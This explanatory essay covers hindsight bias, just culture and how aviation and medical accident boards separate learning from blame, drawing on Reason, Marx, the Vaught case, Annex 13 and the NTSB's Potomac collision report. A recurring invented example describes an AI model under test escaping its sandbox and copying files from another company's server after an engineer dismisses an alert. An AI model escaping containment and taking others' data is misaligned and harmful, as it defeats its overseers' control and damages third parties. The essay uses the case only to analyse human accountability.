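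Investigators also learn afterwards how options that nobody took would have turned out. Baron and Hershey found that students thought less of a man who chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300 if they learned that the gamble would have paid off. After the crash in Tempe, Volvo's simulations showed that the emergency braking Uber had switched off would probably have prevented it. That is a strong reason to leave the braking on in future, but it isn't evidence of what Uber's engineers knew when they switched it off, because Volvo hadn't yet run the simulations.

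An investigator who knows the outcome can easily write what someone should have done instead of describing the situation they faced. For example, "The nurse should have noticed that the readings were old" leaves out what was on the screen. Reporting that the screen showed a low score but not when the readings were taken would explain the nurse's decision and identify something to fix. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes a warning from Woods and colleagues that reviewers who know the outcome tend to miss the uncertainties, trade-offs and competing demands that practitioners faced.

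To reconstruct what people knew, wanted and attended to, safety investigators assume that people's actions made sense to them given those things. They call this local rationality. If an action looks senseless, the investigator treats that as a sign that some facts are missing and keeps looking. The assumption helps to explain conduct without excusing it. For example, Rafaela Vasquez's many earlier trips along the same route may explain why looking at her phone felt safe.

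### What reviewers can do about it

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias achieves very little. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier experiments in which researchers warned people about the bias, urged them to try harder or rewarded unbiased answers, and none of these worked. Methods that change the reviewers' task are more promising.

A review can begin by rebuilding what each person knew at each decision. For the nurse, that means copying the screen as it looked at three o'clock, listing the other patients who needed attention, and noting what the hospital had taught its staff about the score. The investigator writes the account in order from the start of the shift and stops at the decision. Anything discovered later, such as the age of the readings, goes on a separate page. Interviews should happen early, because people misremember their own expectations. Fischhoff and a colleague asked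 students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, the students remembered the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened as higher than they were.

Reviewers need this reconstruction to judge fairly, but it doesn't eliminate hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors heard almost everything the committee had heard, and the judge told them to use only what the city knew at the time, but most still found against the city. Writing down expectations in advance may not be enough either. Blank and colleagues found that scientists who had registered their predictions before a study showed no less hindsight bias about its results.

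The next step is to count how many similar alerts were harmless. Suppose an on-call engineer in a data centre dismisses an alert about an unusual outgoing connection, and the connection turns out to be the start of a break-in. If 1 in 500 earlier alerts of this kind had mattered, then on that record the engineer had a 99.8% chance of being right to dismiss this one.

Whether it was also reasonable to dismiss the alert depends on how much a missed break-in costs. If a proper check takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time, at $80 an hour, it costs $20. Finding one real break-in takes 500 checks on average, or 125 hours of work and $10,000. Ignoring these alerts was sensible if a missed break-in typically costs less than that, but if it costs $1 million, the company should have had somebody checking every one. In that case, the fault would lie mainly with whoever set the staffing and the alert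 threshold, because checking 20 such alerts in a shift would take five hours and the engineer had other work to do.

The investigator has to leave the alert under review out of the count, because including it would turn 1 in 500 into 2 in 501 and almost double the apparent risk. Somebody must also have followed up enough of the earlier alerts to know that they were harmless. If the engineer could see that this alert was different, say because three others had arrived from the same machine within a minute, 1 in 500 is the wrong figure. The case for counting rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. The jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment were told that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, and never as high as the new bridge, but this didn't bring their verdicts into line with the committee's. Publishing the count still lets readers check a reviewer's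 claim that the danger was obvious.

Reviewers can also consider how events might have ended differently, though tests of this method have had mixed results. In a second version of the drawbridge trial, the judge asked jurors to think of all the ways in which the accident might have happened differently or not at all. The instruction made no difference, with 56% of these jurors finding the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't receive it. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the earlier experiments where the method had worked, participants had to state reasons for other outcomes or list facts that supported them. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, describes a different jury instruction as promising. But when Guilbault and colleagues compared groups of studies, the ones that tried to reduce the bias showed no less of it than the rest. Those studies differed in many other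 ways, so the comparison doesn't rule out that some methods help. A review that considers alternative outcomes should have its members write them down.

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers judge the decision without knowing the outcome, but the outcome is hard to hide. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn the outcome. Some evidence suggests that splitting trials lowers the liability juries find, but jurors would probably still guess that an accident had happened, because otherwise there would be no trial. Anyone who joins an accident review would probably guess this too.

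An investigator could reduce outcome bias by mixing the decision in with ordinary ones. Ten experienced nurses might each read twenty descriptions of night shifts, all ending at the moment of decision, without learning which one led to an injury. If eight of the ten would also have put off the check, the investigator has reason to look at conditions on the ward. Where everybody already knows the case, the investigator can use Caplan and colleagues' design and give half the reviewers a milder ending. The difference between the two groups' ratings would show how much the outcome affected them. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* suggests that hospitals take the simpler and almost free step of giving each reviewer specific questions about the process of care. This is professional advice, not an experimental finding.

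### Learning from the outcome

Investigators still need to use what they know of the outcome. An accident is studied for what it revealed, and investigators who ignored the outcome would learn nothing from it. Fischhoff accepted that outcomes can teach. A historian who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars, for example, would be right to raise the estimated odds of their winning such a war after a further victory. There is also evidence that learning and hindsight bias go together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) found that people who showed the bias after learning some facts also got better at estimating related ones.

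Investigators should separate the question of what should change from the question of what people should have known. To decide what should change, they should use everything they now know, including the outcome. The sepsis tool should show the age of its readings whether or not anybody could have foreseen this particular injury. To decide what people should have known, investigators should consider only what those people knew at the time or could reasonably have found out. That includes any warning they were sent but didn't read, so not having read page 40 doesn't excuse the hospital's managers. Confusing the two questions is unfair and also makes it harder to learn from the incident. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". If reviewers decide that the danger was obvious, they will conclude that somebody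 was careless and see little need to change how the organisation detects danger.

Sometimes, though, the outcome is fair evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey pointed out that when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result makes it somewhat more likely that the decision was bad, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide the facts. *Hindsight Evidence*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, argues that courts have no consistent way of using outcomes as evidence like this. Reviewers have less reason to infer a bad decision from the harm when a company hands over its full records, and a company that withholds them has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

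Investigators should guard against hindsight when judging executives as well as operators. After an accident, one rejected safety proposal stands out from the rest, just as one alert does, so an investigator should ask how many similar proposals the company turned down without harm. But executives usually had more time than the operator and more power to ask questions, so they could reasonably have found out more. Uber had already caught drivers using their phones before the Tempe crash, so its managers didn't need hindsight to see that risk.

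## How does just culture separate honest error from recklessness?

After reviewers work out what a person knew at the time, someone must still decide whether to discipline that person. Many airlines and hospitals say they follow a just culture, in which people are disciplined for recklessness or intentional harm but not for honest errors, so that frontline staff will keep reporting the weaknesses they see.

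### Where the idea came from

In the 1990s many safety specialists favoured a "no-blame" culture. James Reason thought this was better than punishing everybody, but that it ignored people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things and offered no way to tell culpable acts from innocent ones. His 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* described a just culture instead, in which an organisation encourages people to give safety information, and even rewards them for it, but everyone knows where the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour lies. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Reason wrote that organisations trying this judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. He called the figure a general indication, and it doesn't come from a controlled study.

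*Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001) is an influential guide for American hospital executives by an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety. It describes a Dallas hospital that gave nurses points for drug errors. An error that harmed nobody earned 5 points for its outcome, one that killed a patient earned 70, and a nurse whose total exceeded 55 could be dismissed. This disciplinary policy had outcome bias, because a death alone could get a nurse dismissed, whereas a drunk nurse who happened to harm nobody might score between 10 and 20.

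Marx also objected to punishing every deliberate rule violation. At one American airline, more than half of the maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and most of those violations were shortcuts that had become normal. If the airline had punished every violation, its mechanics would have started claiming that they had followed the procedure. Marx preferred to ask whether the person had consciously taken a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

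The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, defines a just culture as one in which "front-line operators or other persons" are not punished for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. Staff lose this protection if they commit wilful misconduct, or if they show both a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility. Ordinary carelessness is well below that threshold, so it does not remove the protection.

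The regulation also bars governments from starting proceedings over inadvertent breaches they learn of only from a report. But this rule is subject to national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still be able to bring charges.

### Reason's decision tree

Reason's book includes a decision tree for judging unsafe acts. Reviewers work through the questions below in order for each unsafe act that contributed to the event.

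| Question | Where the answer leads |
|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? | If so, sabotage or something similar, probably a matter for the police |
| Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? | If so, substance abuse, less culpable if there was a medical reason |
| Did the person knowingly break safe operating procedures? | If so, possibly a reckless violation, but a "system-induced" one if the procedures were missing, unworkable, unintelligible or wrong |
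| Might a comparable person have done the same? (the substitution test) | If not, possibly a negligent error, but a "system-induced" one if poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains it |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | A blameless error either way, but with training or counselling if so |

In an invented case, an AI company is testing overnight whether a new model can break into computers. The test runs in a sandbox, a closed-off network intended to keep the model away from the internet. One on-call engineer is watching thirty such runs. At two in the morning, the engineer gets an alert that reads "unexpected outbound traffic, medium severity". The engineer has seen this alert forty times this month, and a routine software update caused it every time. The written procedure is to pause a run "if containment may have failed", but it has no criteria for deciding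 this. Pausing would lose eleven hours of work in the week before a launch. The engineer looks at the log for two minutes, sees an address that resembles the update server's, and lets the run continue. In fact, the model has escaped the sandbox, and by morning it has copied files from another company's server.

The engineer meant to let the run continue but not to let the model break into anything, so this wasn't sabotage, and nobody suspects drugs or alcohol. It is harder to say whether the engineer knowingly broke a procedure. The rule required a pause only if containment might have failed, and the engineer thought it hadn't. If the rule had required a pause after every such alert, the engineer would have broken it knowingly, and reviewers would then ask whether the rule was workable. It probably wasn't, because it would have meant forty pauses a month, each wiping out most of a night's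 work. But if a pause took one click and lost no work, the decision to continue would look reckless.

If reviewers find no knowing violation, they apply the substitution test. They show other on-call engineers the same log, under the same workload and two-minute limit, and ask what they would have done. Reviewers should not reveal the outcome, since knowing it changes people's answers. If most would have let the run continue, blame is inappropriate. If most would have compared the address with a list of approved servers, which takes ten seconds, reviewers consider the engineer's training. An engineer who joined the rota last week and had never seen the list made a system-induced error, but one who had used it for five years may have been negligent.

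A history of earlier errors still doesn't make the engineer culpable. The Global Aviation Information Network notes that repeated errors may come from a task that makes them likely, or from a distressing event in the person's life. Its guide also describes a "foresight test" that Reason later added with Alan Hobbs. Reviewers ask whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely, such as continuing to work while exhausted after a double shift. If so, they still apply the substitution test, because the person may have had a good reason, such as a manager's order to work the double shift.

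The substitution test has a serious limitation: it only compares people with their peers. If the whole team has stopped reading the logs, every colleague will honestly say they would have done the same. The engineer then passes, which is fair, but the result shows only that the shortcut was common, not that it was safe. Reviewers should also ask who let the alert become meaningless, and apply the tree to that manager's decisions. But the manager will be compared with other managers, and will pass too if every AI company has one tired engineer watching thirty runs because its competitors do. Reviewers need a standard from outside the industry to detect that the industry's own standards are too low.

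The psychologist Patrick Hudson's version of the tree, developed for Shell in 2004, at least includes managers from the start. It sets out what managers and supervisors, as well as the worker, must do about each kind of violation. For example, if staff can't follow a procedure and still get the job done, managers have to find out how the procedure came to be approved.

### Marx's three kinds of behaviour

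Marx's 2001 guide used four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. He later settled on three, which he explained in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that increases danger, taken by someone who believes it is the right thing to do. Reckless behaviour means choosing to endanger others, as a drunk driver does. Managers should respond to error by improving the system, to at-risk behaviour by coaching people and redesigning the work, and to recklessness with punishment.

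The engineer's decision could belong in any of these categories. If the engineer misread one digit of the address, that was human error. If they had stopped opening the logs weeks ago because the alert was always harmless, that was at-risk behaviour. If they saw traffic going to an unknown server, realised that the model might be loose and let the run continue to avoid losing the results, that was reckless. The alert and the stolen files are the same in all three versions, so a reviewer can distinguish the versions only by finding out what the engineer noticed and believed.

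Marx would treat the reckless engineer the same way even if the model had stolen nothing. In one blood-bank example from his guide, a worker took blood from a patient who was annoyed by the bright lights, so she or he labelled the tubes at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside. One label ended up on another patient's blood, and the patient had a moderately severe transfusion reaction. In another example, a technologist who disliked her supervisor forged a colleague's initials to avoid asking the supervisor for a required second check. The blood was correct and nobody was harmed. Marx considered the forgery much more culpable than the mislabelling.

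He also accepted that local custom strongly influences what counts as reckless. He told Wachter that doctors on their rounds cleaned their hands only about half as often as they should, and that hospitals tolerated this, although outsiders might have called it reckless. If a hospital declares that skipping a safety check is reckless, its staff will believe it only if the hospital acts accordingly. Staff at an AI company will likewise not take a written rule to "always pause" seriously if the company praises the teams that finish first. The patient-safety organisation ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* describes leaders who can define all three terms correctly but whose personnel policies lead to unjust discipline.

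### Does protection increase reporting?

The best-known hospital study is Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Edmondson expected better-run teams to make fewer drug errors, but across eight units in two hospitals, those with better nurse managers and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, observed the units and interviewed staff, and found that people talked more openly about mistakes in the units with high rates. Edmondson concluded that staff in those units were probably disclosing more errors rather than making more. This explanation is plausible, but the study was small, didn't track units over time, and had no measure of the true number of errors. It also didn't test whether changing how a unit treats its staff would change reporting.

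In the early 2000s, Denmark's parliament passed a law protecting air traffic controllers from penalties for events they reported within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year. That 65-fold increase probably exaggerates the effect. All 15 earlier reports concerned losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together. Reports of those rose roughly threefold, to between 40 and 50, and most of the other reports covered events that controllers hadn't previously been reporting at all. The reform also made it an offence not to report, and the air traffic service hired investigators, briefed its controllers and gave them feedback, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection.

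The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because an aircraft under tow was crossing the runway. A trainee controller had given the clearance. The trainee's coach was also working as tower supervisor, an assistant controller had no ground-radar screen, and the buttons on a new control panel were ambiguous. Prosecutors charged all three controllers, and in 2002 an appeal court found them guilty but imposed no punishment. *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an article from the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, states that controllers filed 50% fewer incident reports during the proceedings, but it gives no source for this figure and no comparison with another country. The controllers' employer was angry and thought it should have been the defendant, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution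 Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024).

Swiss aviation suggests that prosecuting people for errors does not always stop others from reporting incidents. *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023) describes a case from 2011, when two aircraft began taking off on crossing runways at Zurich. Fabian Hummel, the controller, faced charges from 2014. One court acquitted him, another convicted him, and the federal court cleared him in October 2019. A few months earlier, the same court had upheld another controller's conviction over a different incident. Yet incident reports in Switzerland have risen since 2019, which FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, attributes mainly to a better reporting culture, the recovery of air traffic after the pandemic and more jamming of GPS signals. These national totals cover all of aviation, so they could hide a fall in reports from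 controllers. The prosecutions may also have discouraged some reports even though the total rose.

When the European Commission reviewed Regulation 376/2014 after five years, it found that people were filing more reports, and more complete ones, but that the just-culture provisions had been hard to put into practice. The regulation also required organisations to run voluntary reporting systems and analyse the reports they received, so this result has the same weakness as the Danish one. Fear of punishment probably suppresses some reporting, but the evidence doesn't show how much. The evidence that extra reports prevent accidents is weaker still, because reports can rise whether safety improves, worsens or stays the same.

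### RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to give the sedative Versed to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated dispensing cabinet, which releases drugs to staff. The cabinet didn't find Versed because it was searching by generic name, and Versed's generic name is midazolam. She switched to an override setting that gives access to drugs a pharmacist hasn't yet approved for the patient. She then typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

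Vaught missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap that it contained a paralysing agent. Versed is a liquid, but she had to mix this drug from powder. She gave the injection and left without monitoring the patient. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

Some of the safeguards around Vaught were weak. Entering two letters could bring up a paralysing drug, and the scanning area had no barcode reader to check the drug against the patient's record. The hospital had recently had technical trouble with its drug cabinets, and Vaught said that nurses used overrides every day. A hospital witness testified that the trouble had ended weeks before the death.

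Vaught admitted the error as soon as she learned of it, and the hospital dismissed her. The hospital settled with the family and did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to. Federal inspectors learned of the error from an anonymous complaint in 2018 and made the hospital produce a plan of correction. Prosecutors charged only Vaught, although the lead state investigator testified that the hospital bore heavy responsibility. The state nursing board, which had at first decided to take no action, revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation.

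The prosecutors had asked for a conviction for *reckless* homicide. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person is aware of a serious risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person ought to have been aware of it but wasn't. On the homicide charge, the jury chose the offence that doesn't require awareness of the risk, which Marx's definition of recklessness does require.

Picking the wrong drug was human error. Using the override was at most at-risk behaviour if her colleagues did it daily. The missed warnings and the lack of monitoring are harder to excuse, and nurses disagreed about whether a competent colleague could have made the same series of mistakes. But a reviewer applying Reason's tree would also have had to ask the same questions of whoever set up the cabinet's search and whoever left the scanning area without a barcode reader, which no court did.

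The American Nurses Association warned that the prosecution could discourage people from reporting errors, and nurses gathered outside the courthouse to support Vaught. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law giving health workers immunity from criminal charges for errors, except in cases such as gross negligence. Many nurses were most worried that Vaught had reported her mistake, as safety programmes ask, and that her account had then helped to convict her.

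### Who draws the line?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and airline pilot, doubts that a line between honest error and recklessness already exists for reviewers to find. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book *Just Culture*, he accepts that people want a border between tolerable and culpable behaviour, but points out that a legal exception for "gross negligence" leaves open who decides what is gross. The same act can look normal to a colleague, careless to a manager and criminal to a prosecutor. Dekker thinks the important question is who has the authority to draw the line.

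An AI company reviewing its own engineer has something to gain from either finding. If it finds the engineer reckless, its product and managers look better. If it finds that nobody was negligent, it may be better able to defend itself when the company whose files were stolen sues. Neither interest helps it find out what happened. European airlines have less freedom because the European Union requires them to consult staff representatives on their just-culture rules and requires each country to name a body that employees can complain to. The Amsterdam case helped lead to a Dutch proposal that a judge, advised by an industry panel, decide whether a prosecutor may go ahead. These arrangements take the decision away from people with a stake in it, though they don't make "gross negligence" any clearer.

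In Dekker's restorative alternative, reviewers ask who was hurt, what those people need, and who is obliged to meet those needs, instead of which rule somebody broke and what they deserve. The injured company might need to know what the model copied and get help securing its systems. The engineer may also need support, and can be held to account by explaining the night's events in full and helping to redesign the alert.

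Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England that provides mental health services, adopted this approach in 2016. An evaluation by Kaur and colleagues (2019) estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's costs, much of it from fewer suspensions and less absence. The study compared the trust only with its own past, so other changes at Mersey Care could explain some of the improvement. Dekker was also one of the researchers, and an independent team would have been more convincing. The results suggest that a large employer can punish much less without obvious disaster, but they don't show that patients became safer.

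Wachter and Peter Pronovost, both prominent in patient safety, argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that hospitals had made the opposite mistake, using talk of systems to avoid confronting doctors who ignored proven rules such as hand hygiene. They proposed penalties, including a week's loss of patient-care privileges for doctors who persistently failed to clean their hands. Hospitals could impose these penalties only if the problem was important, the evidence for the rule was strong, and they had removed practical obstacles, trained their staff, audited everyone fairly and warned people first.

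This conflicts with just culture less than it seems to, because someone who continues after training and a warning has knowingly accepted the risk. The employer also has obligations under these conditions. The AI company in the example couldn't have met them, since its rule was vague and obeying it destroyed a night's work. If it changed the system so that pausing lost no work, trained its engineers and then found one still ignoring alerts after a warning, a penalty would be reasonable. The same principle should apply to an executive who keeps rejecting requests for a second engineer after being told about missed alerts.

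### Following the machine or overriding it

AI advice also puts operators in what Barry Kirwan, a safety specialist at the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, calls a double bind (*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, 2024). A pilot who crashes is easy to blame either way, as arrogant for ignoring an AI system's advice or as passive for following bad advice. The international air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA (2025), asks what liability controllers will have when following a machine's instructions is recommended or even compulsory.

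Neither following nor overriding a digital assistant is negligent in itself. Suppose a controller and an assistant disagree 100 times, and the assistant is right 90 times. A controller who always follows the assistant will be wrong 10 times, while one who always overrides it will be wrong 90 times. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, following is the better policy. But after each of the 10 failures, a reviewer will find that the controller had the right answer and gave it up.

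However, the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. If wrongly following the assistant risks a collision while wrongly overriding it delays a flight by two minutes, overriding could be right even at those odds. A controller with twenty seconds to act can't work this out, but an air traffic organisation can collect the figures and decide in advance what its controllers should normally do. A reviewer should therefore first ask what guidance the organisation had given.

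Staffing can also determine whether discipline is fair. In the sepsis case, the hospital cut a nursing post because it expected the software to monitor the patients. A nurse who distrusted every "low risk" score would have had to keep checking all sixteen patients by hand, with one fewer colleague. The hospital had in effect decided that its nurses would follow the score, so disciplining one of them for doing so would be unfair.

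The answer also depends on how much the machine does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines six categories, from machine-learning support already in use to systems that run everything and leave humans no way to intervene. Kirwan is most concerned about two categories in between. In one, the AI negotiates with people and starts tasks on its own. In the other, it runs the operation while a human watches and steps in if needed. As with the autopilots that Elish described, the human may not be ready to take over in time. Kirwan expects that after an accident, developers will still be tempted to say the human was in charge. If approval is stricter for more autonomous systems, developers also have a reason to understate how autonomous their products are.

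Kirwan's paper rests on the judgement of three experts who worked through a safety-culture questionnaire, not on accidents involving such systems. But aviation has seen something similar with ordinary automation. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, some pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. Kirwan writes that it was "finally accepted that the design needed to change" only after a second crash. Those pilots were applying a kind of substitution test, but they weren't in the cockpit and already knew how the flight had ended.

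The European definition of just culture offers some help because it ties protection to a person's experience and training. An employer that has never taught its staff how an AI system fails has little basis for blaming them when they don't recognise a failure. In Eurocontrol's magazine *HindSight*, Baumgartner and Malakis call for formal training of controllers and suggest that the line between negligence and honest mistakes may need redrawing. Another *HindSight* article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle* (2023), proposes a sliding scale of liability so that the burden doesn't fall on human operators alone. However, nobody can train a controller to spot an error that the screen doesn't reveal. In that case, investigators should question the developer who designed the screen and the organisation that bought it.

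If staff expect blame whether or not they agree with the machine, they will probably choose whatever is easiest to defend, which may mean agreeing with it whenever they are unsure. Kirwan also fears that they will leave their doubts out of their reports. A controller who writes "I considered that the AI might be right, but relied on my own experience" gives investigators the information they need to improve the system, but a prosecutor could use the same sentence against the controller.

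## How do accident boards in aviation and medicine investigate without deciding guilt?

Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from any inquiry into guilt and limits what courts can obtain from investigators, so that witnesses will keep talking. Medicine has copied parts of this arrangement, with less success.

### Annex 13

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, maintains the international rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) sets out the main ones. The "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each country must have an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator, because the regulator may have contributed to the accident, for example by certifying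 the aircraft or designing the airspace. The investigation must also be separate from any proceedings to apportion blame.

The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The country that built the aircraft can take part, and a country that lost citizens can send an expert to visit the scene and see the factual information that is released, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

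The annex also protects certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information and the investigators' draft analysis. Investigators may use these records for safety and quote them in the final report where they bear on the analysis. Nobody may release them for another purpose unless an authority named by the government, which can be a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and later ones. Suppose a prosecutor wants a controller's interview to prove that the controller saw an alert. The authority should refuse if other evidence proves it. Otherwise, it has to weigh the prosecution against the chance that future witnesses will keep quiet.

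Many countries haven't put these rules into practice. According to Desjardin, ICAO's audits up to October 2020 found worldwide implementation of 49% for laws protecting cockpit recordings, and 42% for arrangements that let investigators and courts cooperate while keeping their inquiries separate. Some governments have also ended investigations early or handed them to other bodies, so that the final report came late or never. In response, ICAO amended the annex in March 2026 to clarify that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest hand the investigation to another country. The amendment applies from November 2028.

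### From the crash site to the final report

The NTSB sends a team to a major accident within hours. An investigator-in-charge divides the work among groups that cover subjects such as engines, air traffic control and human performance. The board has only about 400 staff for all forms of transport, so it relies on technical experts from organisations whose products, staff or operations were involved. Under this "party system", the board might invite an airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union to join the same investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, takes part by law. Lawyers, insurers and people representing claimants may not take part.

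The parties' experts help examine the wreckage and check their group's factual notes. They can also propose findings to the board, but the board's staff writes the analysis.

The board then publishes the evidence in a public docket, which usually includes interview transcripts. This is more open than Annex 13 requires, and a controller who talks to the NTSB can expect the transcript to be made public. People still talk to investigators, though the board can also subpoena them.

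In big cases the board takes testimony at a public hearing. Its members, at most five, finally meet in public to vote on the report. The report contains numbered findings, a statement of probable cause, and recommendations, each for a specific action by a named organisation. The board can't order anyone to comply. The Department of Transportation has to respond within 90 days to the recommendations it receives, but it can refuse them.

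Federal law (section 1154(b) of Title 49) bars any part of a board report on an accident from being admitted or used in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The board's regulations apply this ban to its conclusions but not to its investigators' factual reports. A widow suing an airline can therefore use the investigators' measurements, but she needs her own expert to explain them to the jury. The law doesn't mention criminal trials.

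### Companies inside the investigation

The party system brings companies with a great deal to lose into the investigation. The research organisation RAND criticised this in *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study the board had commissioned. RAND pointed out that a finding about the cause can decide who pays in later lawsuits, even if the report is inadmissible, and urged the board to use more outside experts. Families have no equivalent access, and their lawyers see the evidence only when the board publishes it.

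A party to an investigation can also hold back what it knows. In 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York when vapour in a fuel tank ignited. In 1980 Boeing had studied overheating in the fuel tanks of a military 747, but investigators didn't receive the study until 1999.

The board's main sanction is to remove a party from an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a crash in Mountain View, California, that killed a driver whose Model X was steering itself. Tesla had published its own account blaming the driver while the investigation was still under way. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw.

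The system has lasted because only the manufacturer fully understands the machine, and because a manufacturer that takes part can start fixing a fault before the report comes out. The parties also check each other's claims. If an aircraft maker blames the pilots, the pilots' union is also a party and can use its own experts to challenge the claim. An investigation of an AI company that had built the model, run the test and employed the engineer on duty would lack that check, because the company would be the only party.

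### One probable cause

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the "cause or probable cause" of an accident, and critics have long objected to the phrase. C.O. Miller, a former head of the board's aviation safety bureau, called a 1991 paper *Down with "Probable Cause"*. If an accident needed five conditions, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so choosing one as *the* cause depends on the investigator's priorities as well as the evidence. Readers also tend to stop at the first cause listed, as they could with the Tempe report, which named the driver first. Australia's ATSB avoids the problem by listing contributing factors.

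A short statement of cause does have one advantage, which is that the board must commit to a view of what mattered most. A list of thirty factors of equal rank can hide this. In its largest recent case, the board kept the phrase but used it for a four-sentence statement covering several organisations.

### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a helicopter route that passed under the approach to that runway. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners.

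About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to runway 33. Poor radio reception cut out the word "circling", so the crew didn't learn that the jet would turn towards their route. The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for "visual separation", which meant the crew would watch the jet and avoid it themselves. The controller agreed. But the jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five sets of lights approaching from the south, and the board concluded that the instructor hadn't positively identified it. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter pilots happened to press the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that".

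*Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026) reports that, to investigate the midair collision over the Potomac River, the NTSB formed 13 groups, held a 33-hour hearing over three days, and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations almost exactly a year after the collision. A reviewer in a hurry could have simply concluded that a pilot watched the wrong lights and a controller failed to warn anybody. The table draws on the board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026).

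| | What the board found | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter crew | Reported the jet in sight without identifying it, and flew above the route's maximum altitude | Army training on airline traffic at the airport, and guidance on altimeter error |
| Jet's crew | Saw the helicopter about one second before impact; their warning system could not give avoidance instructions so low | Better collision warnings, and helicopter routes shown on approach procedures |
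| Tower staff | Under heavy workload, gave inadequate advisories and no safety alerts | Tools for judging risk during a shift, time limits for supervisors, written reasons for combining jobs |
| FAA | Put the route close to the approach path, did not review it as required, and did not act on warnings | New design criteria, checks that annual reviews take place, and an independent panel on safety culture |
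| Army | Missed the fact that its helicopters regularly flew above the route's altitude limits | Flight-data monitoring and a dedicated safety management system for flying |
| Airlines | Scheduled flights in ways that strained the tower | FAA rules to keep schedules within the airport's capacity |

The analysis of the controller is a good example of local rationality. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the board's chairwoman, reproduces it at length. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier, with about ten aircraft, and said he would have asked for his two jobs to be split if two more helicopters had arrived. Ninety seconds before the collision he had twelve aircraft, and in the last two minutes he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions. The tower had no guidance on when a controller should ask for relief. Pilots had kept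 themselves apart visually so often that he had little reason to expect this crew to fail.

The board still counted the controllers' poor prioritising and missing alerts among the causes. It also rejected short staffing as the reason one person had both jobs, because the tower had enough people to split them if the supervisor had chosen to.

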